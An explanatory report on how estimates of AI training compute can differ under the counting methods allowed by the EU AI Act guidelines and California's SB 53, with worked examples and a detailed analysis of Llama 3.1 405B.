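# How far training-compute estimates for published AI models can differ under the permitted counting methods

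## How training compute is calculated and which legal thresholds depend on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training a small commercial language model takes something like 10^23 FLOP, and training the largest takes more than a thousand times as much.

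Legislators became interested in training compute because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model and estimate it before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and cost, so a threshold singles out the developers with the most resources. The study concedes that the link between compute and ability is loose, since better algorithms keep getting more ability out of the same compute.

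Three thresholds matter most:

- **10^23 FLOP.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model above this mark as "general-purpose", with duties such as documentation and a copyright policy, if it can generate language, or images or video from text.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this mark the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk", which brings safety duties; the figure still stood in the July 2026 wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.
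- **10^26 operations.** California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" above this mark, and the count includes later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary.

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design and data (the architecture-based estimate) or from the chips used and how long they ran (the hardware-based estimate). The Commission lets the provider, the AI Act's term for the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market, choose the method, within an error margin. Two people can therefore follow the rules and get different totals for the same model. How far apart can those totals be, and can the choice between them move a model across a legal threshold?

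### Counting from the model's design

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training text is split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the computer performs a forward pass, which runs the text through the layers to predict the next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in that prediction. The developer's software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

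The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each parameter, the computer multiplies the matching input by that parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is one multiplication and one addition.

The backward pass costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the reason: at every layer the computer needs two separate results. It needs to know how the error depends on the layer's parameters, in order to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, in order to pass the calculation back to the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. Two lots of 2 FLOP make 4, and with the 2 from the forward pass the total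 is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens here means tokens processed. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, it counts twice.

The 6 in the formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Chips often perform both as one instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as a single operation, which would halve the answer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, counts two because chip makers do so when they state the speed of their products. The formula also leaves out some work. In the attention step, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, the number of operations grows with the length of the text and not only with the number of parameters. At ordinary text lengths this is a small correction (about 6% for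 one large model that Erben and colleagues checked), but they advise a more detailed formula where a developer trains mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. A plain parameter count can also overstate the work a little, because some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. For example, a model keeps a table with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and looking up a row takes no multiplication.

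The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for one token are called active parameters. Only these add to the computation, so the formula should count them rather than all the parameters in the model. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model contains 100 billion parameters, uses 10 billion per token, and trains on 1 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. With all parameters, it gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is ten times too high and wrongly puts the model above the 10^23 threshold.

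### Counting from chips and hours

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines. Developers train on graphics processors (GPUs), and they keep track of usage in GPU-hours: one GPU in use for one hour. A hundred chips running for ten hours and a thousand chips running for one hour both come to 1,000 GPU-hours. The estimate is then

**training compute = number of chips × time × peak performance × utilisation**

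with the time in seconds. Peak performance is the most operations per second that the chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieved.

Peak performance depends on the number format, which sets how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses to store each number. Developers have mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers and have moved some of the work to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster. NVIDIA (2022) explained when it announced its H100 chip that the 8-bit format halves the storage and doubles the speed compared with 16 bits. Shorter numbers take less time to move in and out of memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. The H100's shortest format is 8 bits, but newer chips also offer 4-bit formats, which bring roughly the same gains again.

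An operation counts as one FLOP at either 8 or 16 bits, so training the same model on the same tokens takes the same number of FLOP in both formats. The 8-bit run finishes sooner because the same chip can do twice as many operations per hour, so the format affects only the hardware-based estimate.

The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. NVIDIA's own page lists double those figures, 1,979 trillion for the 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, each with an asterisk. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half without it. With sparsity, the developer sets half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the lower, "dense" figures are the right ones. The 1,979 figure is easy to misuse because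 it is both the dense 8-bit peak and the doubled 16-bit peak.

At 40% utilisation of its dense 16-bit peak, one H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, reaching the 10^23 FLOP threshold takes about 70,000 H100-hours, or three days on a thousand chips. Reaching the 10^25 threshold takes 7 million H100-hours, or about a month on ten thousand chips, and reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long.

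### Three quantities called utilisation

No large training run comes near the chips' peak speed, because chips must wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues report that language models usually reach 20% to 60% of peak, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. But engineers use "utilisation" for at least three different quantities, and only one of them gives the same kind of total as the 6 × parameters × tokens formula.

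Model FLOP utilisation, called "utilisation" from here on, is the share of the hardware's peak speed used, counting only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Engineers calculate it from training speed. A dense model with 10 billion parameters needs 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so an H100 at its 16-bit peak could process about 16,500 tokens per second. If it processes 6,600, utilisation is 40%.

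Another measure, usually called hardware FLOP utilisation, divides all executed operations by the chips' peak. Chips often do more arithmetic than the mathematics requires. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them later. If the whole forward pass is repeated, the chips execute 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A run with 40% utilisation counting only required operations then has 53% hardware FLOP utilisation. Recomputation doesn't change the resulting model, and the Commission allows providers to leave it out.

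Monitoring software commonly reports the percentage of time a GPU had some task running, including time the task spent waiting for data. This percentage can be above 90% during a run that achieves 40% of the chip's peak throughput, so it is almost useless for estimating the number of operations.

The Commission's version of the hardware formula asks for the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" and does not define the term.

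### One model, counted both ways

Take an invented dense model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. From its design,

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose the developer trained the model on H100s with 16-bit numbers and reached 40% utilisation. Each chip did 0.40 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, 6 × 10^22 operations take about 1.52 × 10^8 seconds of chip time, or 42,000 H100-hours.

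Someone who doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens can start from the 42,000 H100-hours instead. With the correct utilisation of 40%, 42,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 gives 6 × 10^22 again. If they don't know the utilisation and assume 50%, as the European Commission did in its own worked examples, the result is 7.5 × 10^22, a quarter higher for the same training run. The table shows the results for other inputs.

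| Inputs, with 42,000 H100-hours throughout | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 989 trillion per second, 30% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| 989 trillion per second, 40% utilisation (the true value) | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| 989 trillion per second, 50% utilisation | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| 989 trillion per second, 53% (all executed operations) | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| 1,979 trillion per second (the "with sparsity" peak), 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^23 |
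| 989 trillion per second, 95% (share of time busy) | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Either of the mistakes in the last two rows would put the model over the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The reasonable guesses of 30% and 50% would not, but that is partly luck. If the same model had been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, its compute would be estimated at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and raising the guess from 40% to 50% would bring the estimate to 1.1 × 10^23.

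The agreement at 40% is somewhat circular. A developer who measures utilisation from training speed has already used the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, so the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates must agree, apart from bookkeeping errors. They differ when someone assumes the utilisation or measures a different quantity under that name. Reversing the calculation gives the implied utilisation, which is the value that would make the two estimates equal. For the invented model it is 40%. An implied utilisation of 90% would suggest that one of the published inputs is wrong or that the developer used a faster number format.

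Specialists disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the design whenever it can, because hardware-based estimates usually need a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs or the size of their datasets. Both choices are sensible, since Epoch AI has to work with what developers publish, while a regulator can ask for the logs.

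It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, Erben and colleagues report a 1.4-fold difference (± 0.68) between the two kinds of estimate and call the results comparable. That is reasonable for research, since even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates have a range of a factor of three in either direction. But a 1.4-fold difference can determine whether a model near a legal threshold crosses it. It would move a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, past a threshold of 10^25, but would leave a model at 10^24 well below it.

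Much of that spread may not be available to a provider with complete logs, because it does not have to guess its own utilisation. Its total can still vary with the peak hardware throughput it uses when a run mixes number formats, how detailed a formula it applies, and which activities it includes (pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data).

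## Which ways of counting the rules allow

Of the three thresholds, only the two European ones come with instructions for counting, which the European Commission put in an annex to its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

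Neither threshold is absolute. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less as a systemic risk. The Commission also allows exceptions above and below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

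The counting rules appear not to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes to compute thresholds. The update dates the European Commission's guidelines to April and July 2026, which looks like a mistake because the 10^23 test it describes is the one from 2025, and in May 2026 the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the 2025 version.

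The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without going back to the legislature, so it could change faster than most law. The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A technical standard could also settle the counting method. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues for standardised methods. By October 2026, however, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

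### The choice of method

A provider may use any method, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement". The European Commission expects the provider to record the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The annex describes the architecture-based and hardware-based methods without ranking them, and providers are to choose "as appropriate to what is being estimated". They therefore seem free to combine methods, for example by using a formula for pre-training and GPU logs for everything afterwards.

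Providers have this freedom partly because they estimate compute early. In its answers to common questions about the AI Act, the European Commission expects them to make an estimate before a large pre-training run begins. They then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. An estimate made this early relies on forecast utilisation and a planned number of tokens.

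For the architecture-based method, the Commission's general formula multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. The annex gives 6 × parameters × tokens only as an approximation for some large dense models, where "parameters" means total parameters. It does not mention mixture-of-experts models, but the general formula covers only operations that the model performs, so estimates for these models must count only active parameters.

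The Commission also tries to tell providers when the short formula is accurate enough, and here it seems to have made a slip. According to a footnote, the formula works if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the tokens in its context, which is the stretch of text it processes at once. Every modern language model passes that test. One with a billion parameters would pass it with a context of a billion tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In a standard design, the attention step adds roughly this much to the formula's total:

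extra work ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

With a width of 8,000, the extra work is about 8% for a context of 8,000 tokens and 100% for a context of 96,000 tokens. A provider that trained mainly on texts of 96,000 tokens and relied on the footnote would therefore leave out half of its operations.

For the hardware-based method, the Commission also does not say which number format's peak to use or define "GPU utilisation". Neither gap matters much to a provider that measures utilisation from training speed, because doubling the peak halves the measured utilisation. The gaps do matter when someone assumes a utilisation instead of measuring it.

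When a cluster has several types of chip, the Commission tells providers to average their peak speeds, which can introduce a smaller error. Suppose half of the chips peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at 40% utilisation, and the other half peak at 300 trillion and run at 50%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a total about 6% too high.

Under the rules, all operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a provider cannot count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

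### Which activities count

For the 10^25 test, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters. It also includes the forward passes that generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges existing models, or starts training from an older model's trained parameters, it also has to count the compute that produced those models.

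Providers need not count:

- evaluations, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data
- recomputed activations
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs

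The Commission warns that this list may change as the technology does.

Synthetic data shows how much these rules can matter. Take the invented model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, which needed 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose that another model with 100 billion parameters wrote all of its training text, and that the developer kept one token in ten. Writing a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so the cost was

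2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 33 times the cost of the training itself. If the developer publishes the dataset, it no longer has to count any of this. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text that a provider collects from the web. It makes less sense for text that the provider has just generated on its own chips, but the wording covers both. Whether publishing only the kept tenth also removes the cost of the discarded nine tenths is unclear.

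The count also depends on how a company reuses an older model, even when the resulting models might be equally capable. Suppose a company wants a smaller version of a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it cuts parts out of the large model and trains the rest a little further, the small model inherits weights, so the whole 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts and the small model is above the threshold before the further training is added. If the company instead trains a new small model on the large model's outputs, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not count, but the forward passes that produced the outputs do if the company keeps the outputs private.

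For models without systemic risk, the European Commission uses a narrower definition that counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Under this definition, the invented model's count for the 10^23 threshold stays at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, because writing the text changed none of its parameters. The full 2.06 × 10^24 FLOP counts only toward the 10^25 threshold, which the model doesn't reach. But the Commission contradicts this in its answers to common questions, which describe a general-purpose model as one with more than 10^23 FLOP of *cumulative* compute. By that description, the model is well over the 10^23 threshold.

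Both definitions are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a program or a reward model grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Training the reward model is exempt, but the exemption does not mention running it, so the grading probably counts under the general rule. The narrower definition requires compute to contribute "directly" to parameter updates, and it is unclear whether generating the answers does.

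It is also somewhat unclear when the counting stops. The Commission treats every version a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, which suggests that fine-tuning after release adds to the total. But the passage of the AI Act that explains cumulative compute mentions only work "prior to deployment".

### How far apart two acceptable reports can be

The margin is 30% of the reported estimate. If T is the true amount and R is the report, then T may differ from R by at most 0.3 × R:

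0.7 × R ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × R

Solving for the report gives

T ÷ 1.3 ≤ R ≤ T ÷ 0.7

So an acceptable report lies between 0.77 and 1.43 times the true compute, and the highest is 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.86 times the lowest. The range extends further above the true value than below it because the Commission measures the error as a percentage of the reported figure.

For a threshold L, an acceptable report can fall at or below L only if T is at most 1.3 × L, and above L only if T is more than 0.7 × L. Both are possible when the true compute is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the threshold. For the two European thresholds that means:

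| Threshold (FLOP) | True compute for which acceptable reports can fall on either side |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 7 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 |

The invented model's 6 × 10^22 FLOP is outside the range, so no acceptable report can put it above 10^23. Its acceptable reports run from 4.6 × 10^22 to 8.6 × 10^22. If the true utilisation is 40%, assuming 50% gives 7.5 × 10^22, which passes. Assuming 30% gives 4.5 × 10^22, which just fails, although it is also off by ten percentage points. Using hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes recomputed activations, gives 8.0 × 10^22 and passes. Using the "with sparsity" peak or the share of time the GPUs are busy gives a figure that fails by a wide margin. The Commission never defined "GPU utilisation", but its error margin therefore rules out the worst misreading of the term.

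The limit of 1.86 applies only when both reports have the same scope. The Commission says that providers "need not" count recomputed activations, so they may choose to. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, counting it raises the true amount by a third. The highest acceptable report is then almost 2.5 times the lowest. Synthetic data can create a much larger difference, such as the factor of 33 above.

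Margins of error also compound when a rule depends on the ratio of two estimates. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the true share is 20%. If both estimates are within the permitted margin but err in opposite directions, the reported share can be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

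These calculations assume that the margin is a tolerance for honest error. Whether a provider that knows its true total may report a lower one is a legal question that can't be settled by calculation.

### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a brief from an industry body that large AI developers set up. It has no legal force, but a developer could cite it as accepted practice where a law gives no method. Like the Commission, it recommends counting operations equally at every precision, excluding recomputed activations, and, for a model that combines several trained models, counting the compute of all of them.

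On the choice of method, the Forum considers a formula based on the model's design more precise and often preferable, but accepts a hardware-based total as well. Its hardware formula multiplies chip-days by peak performance, with no mention of utilisation. Taken literally, this counts operations that the chips could have done but didn't. The invented model's 42,000 H100-hours would come to

42,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

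which is two and a half times the true figure and far outside the Commission's margin. The formula still works as a quick screen. No chip exceeds its peak, so a model that stays below a threshold on this count is certainly below it. The Forum itself suggests using the hardware-based method for initial assessments and for narrowing down which models need a closer look.

The Forum accepts shortcuts in the formula, such as ignoring the table of token embeddings or the routing component of a mixture-of-experts model, if together they change the total by less than 5%. Two totals that each stay within 5% of the full count differ by a factor of at most about 1.1. The Commission allows 30%, but that margin also has to cover forecasts and missing data.

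The Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model. The Commission has no rule on these beyond its exemptions for research and failed experiments, so it is unclear whether to count training that a developer abandons after a fault, before restarting from an earlier saved copy. The abandoned work contributed nothing to the final parameters, which is a good argument for leaving it out. But GPU logs include it, and if it took up 10% of the GPU-hours, a total taken straight from the logs would be 11% higher than one without it. The brief does not cover synthetic data or distillation, where the largest differences in scope arise.

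### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition gives no formula, error margin or list of exemptions. A developer may choose how to estimate the number, but its duties depend on the computing power it actually used or intends to use.

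The law's wording does not settle whether developers should count recomputed activations. The chips perform these operations during training, so a literal reader would count them, but the Frontier Model Forum would not. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the total, which takes a model over the 10^26 threshold if it needs between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations without recomputation. It is equally unclear whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, because the law lists activities that developers must include but does not say that the list is complete.

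California's rules are clearer about models built on other models. The original training run counts towards a fine-tuned model's total, so a lightly modified version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not take on a frontier developer's duties.

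New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original version, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs and had a separate clause on distillation. The final version adopts California's approach to which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's definition has neither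 a cost test nor a distillation clause.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists regulatory oversight among the remaining differences between the New York and California laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the state's act, which it might use to prescribe a counting method.

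### Permitted, unsettled and excluded choices

The table sorts the main counting choices for the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds into those the rules permit, those they exclude, and those they leave unsettled. The "excluded" group also covers choices that no rule mentions but that count operations nobody performed.

| Choice | EU guidelines (10^25) | California (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based or hardware-based method | Permitted | Unsettled; no method given |
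| Leaving out small terms in the formula | Permitted within the margin | Unsettled |
| Assuming a utilisation before training | Permitted as a best judgement | Unsettled |
| Assuming a utilisation despite having logs | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Giving 8-bit operations less weight | Excluded | Excluded |
| Using total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model | Excluded | Excluded |
| Using the "with sparsity" peak for ordinary training | Excluded | Excluded |
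| Leaving out recomputed activations | Permitted | Unsettled |
| Leaving out fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Excluded | Excluded |
| Leaving out unpublished synthetic data | Excluded | Unsettled |
| Leaving out the training of a distillation parent | Permitted | Unsettled |
| Leaving out the running of a reward model | Unsettled | Unsettled |

If a model's totals under the permitted methods, all calculated for the same scope, fall on both sides of a threshold, the choice of method can decide the model's legal status. If the total crosses the threshold only because of a choice the rules leave unsettled, the model's status depends on a reading of the law that a regulator or court could reject.

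The test also has to account for what the person counting knows. If an outsider can only guess that utilisation is between 30% and 50%, their highest estimate will be 1.7 times their lowest, but that uncertainty does not justify a wider range for a provider with logs. If the true total is below 0.7 or above 1.3 times a European threshold, only a change in which activities count can change whether an acceptable estimate exceeds the threshold.

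## Llama 3.1 405B: far above the European threshold, below the American one

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense language model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta published nearly everything needed for either counting method, which is unusual for a model of this size. The GPU-hours below come from Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes in the family. The other values come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper by Meta's Llama Team.

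| Input | Published value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s, using 16-bit numbers |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million |
| Speed per chip | 380 to 430 trillion operations per second |
| Utilisation | 38% to 43% |
| Meta's own total | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

### From the design

The short formula gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

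Meta's own total is the same number rounded, so Meta probably used this formula. An estimate made before training would also have been close. Meta's engineers extrapolated from small training runs that the best model for their compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP for that plan, 5% more than for the model they trained.

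The formula leaves out attention, but the published design gives enough detail to add it. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. In each layer, attention compares a token with every earlier token in the text and then combines information from those tokens. Each of these two steps takes 2 × 16,384 FLOP per earlier token. The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total is 12 × 126 × 16,384 FLOP for every earlier token.

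For most of the run, Meta trained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, in which a token has about 4,096 earlier ones on average. Attention then costs

12 × 126 × 16,384 × 4,096 ≈ 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token,

or 4% of the 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP that the short formula allows for each token. Late in pre-training, Meta lengthened the stretches in six stages to 131,072 tokens, and at that length attention adds 67%. (The footnote in the European Commission's guidelines would still call it negligible.) The long stretches made up only about 800 billion tokens, 5% of the total. If all of them had the full length, attention over the whole run adds

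(14.8 × 10^12 × 1.0 × 10^11) + (0.8 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues made their own fuller count for this model and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference from the short formula that they put at about 6%.

Both fuller counts are probably a little high. Most of the six stages used sequences shorter than 131,072 tokens. Meta also packed several documents into one sequence and blocked attention between them, which reduces the computation. Leaving out the token embedding table, which has about 2.1 billion parameters, lowers the total by another 0.5%.

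NVIDIA, which uses the model to benchmark its chips, counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the short formula gives. Counting each token's comparisons with both earlier and later tokens would add 8% to the short formula's result, so NVIDIA probably counted both, although the model never uses the comparisons with later tokens. At NVIDIA's rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP.

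A larger uncertainty is whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion used for long-context training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes long-context training in one place as one of the final stages of pre-training, which suggests that they do. In another, it describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens at the shorter length before the long-context stage, which suggests that they don't. If the 800 billion are additional, the short formula gives 3.99 × 10^25 and the fuller count gives 4.27 × 10^25. Meta knows which reading is right, so it can choose only between the two counting methods, whose results differ by about 7% under either reading.

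### From the GPU-hours

The card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (It also gives 39.3 million, the total for the three models in the family, and using that by mistake would inflate the estimate by 27%.) At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have done

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.10 × 10^26 operations.

The estimate is that number multiplied by the utilisation.

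| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Meta, stretches of 131,072 tokens on 16,384 chips | 4.17 × 10^25 |
| 41% | Meta, stretches of 8,192 tokens on 16,384 chips | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| 43% | Meta, stretches of 8,192 tokens on 8,192 chips | 4.72 × 10^25 |
| 50% | the European Commission's worked examples | 5.49 × 10^25 |
| 100% | no utilisation factor | 1.10 × 10^26 |

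None of these estimates is close to the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate would fall to that threshold if utilisation were 9% and rise to the American threshold of 10^26 if it were 91%. Someone could arrive at 91% only by mistaking the share of time the chips were busy for utilisation.

The estimate in the 50% row, 5.49 × 10^25, is within the same margin only if the true amount is at least 70% of that, or 3.84 × 10^25. The short formula gives slightly less, 3.79 × 10^25, while the fuller count, which includes attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25. An outsider who copied the utilisation from the European Commission's examples would therefore be within the margin only if attention is counted. Either way, the model exceeds the European threshold, since every figure involved is at least three times that amount.

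Meta's 38% to 43% is also not quite the number that the rules ask for. The Commission's formula uses the average utilisation over the whole duration of use. Meta's percentages describe how fast particular set-ups ran while they were training, and the hours on the card probably include time when the chips were waiting or restarting. The average over all the hours should therefore be lower, and the implied utilisation is indeed lower:

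3.79 × 10^25 ÷ 1.10 × 10^26 ≈ 35%, or 37% with attention.

The 37% is the fairer figure to compare with Meta's percentages, because Meta's speeds almost certainly include attention. Meta reports 380 trillion operations per second per chip for the longest text sequences. If that figure excluded attention, each chip would actually have been doing about 630 trillion, or 64% of its peak, which is above the usual range.

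Meta could calculate the true average from its own logs, and the two methods would then agree. The gap between 4.06 × 10^25 and the table's estimates of 4.17 to 5.49 × 10^25 therefore comes from outsiders' uncertainty about that average. Meta could not honestly use the gap to pick a convenient number.

### Why the card lists more hours than the formula needs

Meta reports a speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip when training on 16,384 chips with text sequences of ordinary length. At that speed, 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP takes 26.3 million H100-hours. The model card lists 4.5 million more. Several things could explain the difference, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

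| Possible cause | Hours it could explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, including the long-context stages | about 2.1 million | calculated from the published design |
| Restarts, maintenance and other lost time | up to 3.1 million | Meta reports the losses; that the card's hours include them is an inference |
| Long-context tokens on top of the 15.6 trillion | about 1.4 million | one reading of the paper |
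| Fine-tuning and generating its data | perhaps 0.7 million | conjecture; the card does not say whether its hours include this |
| Slower training early on | unknown | conjecture |

Together these come to more than 4.5 million, so they cannot all apply in full.

Attention and lost time are enough to account for the GPU-hours on the model card. If attention is counted and long-context training runs at its slower 380 trillion operations per second per GPU, the work needs about 28.4 million GPU-hours, or 92% of the listed total. This is consistent with Meta's report that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

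The lost time is also roughly consistent with the number of faults. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart, because all the chips work on the same step. If interruptions took up 8% of those 54 days, each one lasted about 13 minutes, which seems reasonable for restarting a job on 16,000 chips. Erben and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, in which GPU failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1%, or under two minutes per failure. Part of the difference may be that Meta's figure also covers planned maintenance and time spent starting jobs and saving copies of the model.

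Slower early training is plausible but harder to check. All of Meta's published speeds are for steps of 16 million tokens, the size it used for most of the run. For the first 2.87 trillion tokens, it used steps of 4 million and then 8 million. Smaller steps can leave each chip with less work between exchanges of data, but Meta may have used fewer chips at that point, which would offset this. Heat also slowed the chips by 1% to 2% in the middle of the day, which is too little to matter here.

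The 92% figure is consistent with "more than 90%", but that doesn't prove that lost time explains the rest. If the long-context tokens were additional to the 15.6 trillion, the work would need 29.8 million hours, or 97% of the card's total, which is also more than 90%.

### What else could count

Choices about scope change the total little for this model. Meta did not recompute activations while training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so for most of the run there are no recomputation operations to count. If Meta recomputed all activations during the long-context stages, counting those operations would raise the total by about 3%.

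After pre-training, Meta fine-tuned the model in six rounds. In each round, the latest version typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, a reward model selected the best, and Meta trained on the selected answers along with other data. Both the EU and California count the compute used for fine-tuning, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate any answers that Meta did not publish.

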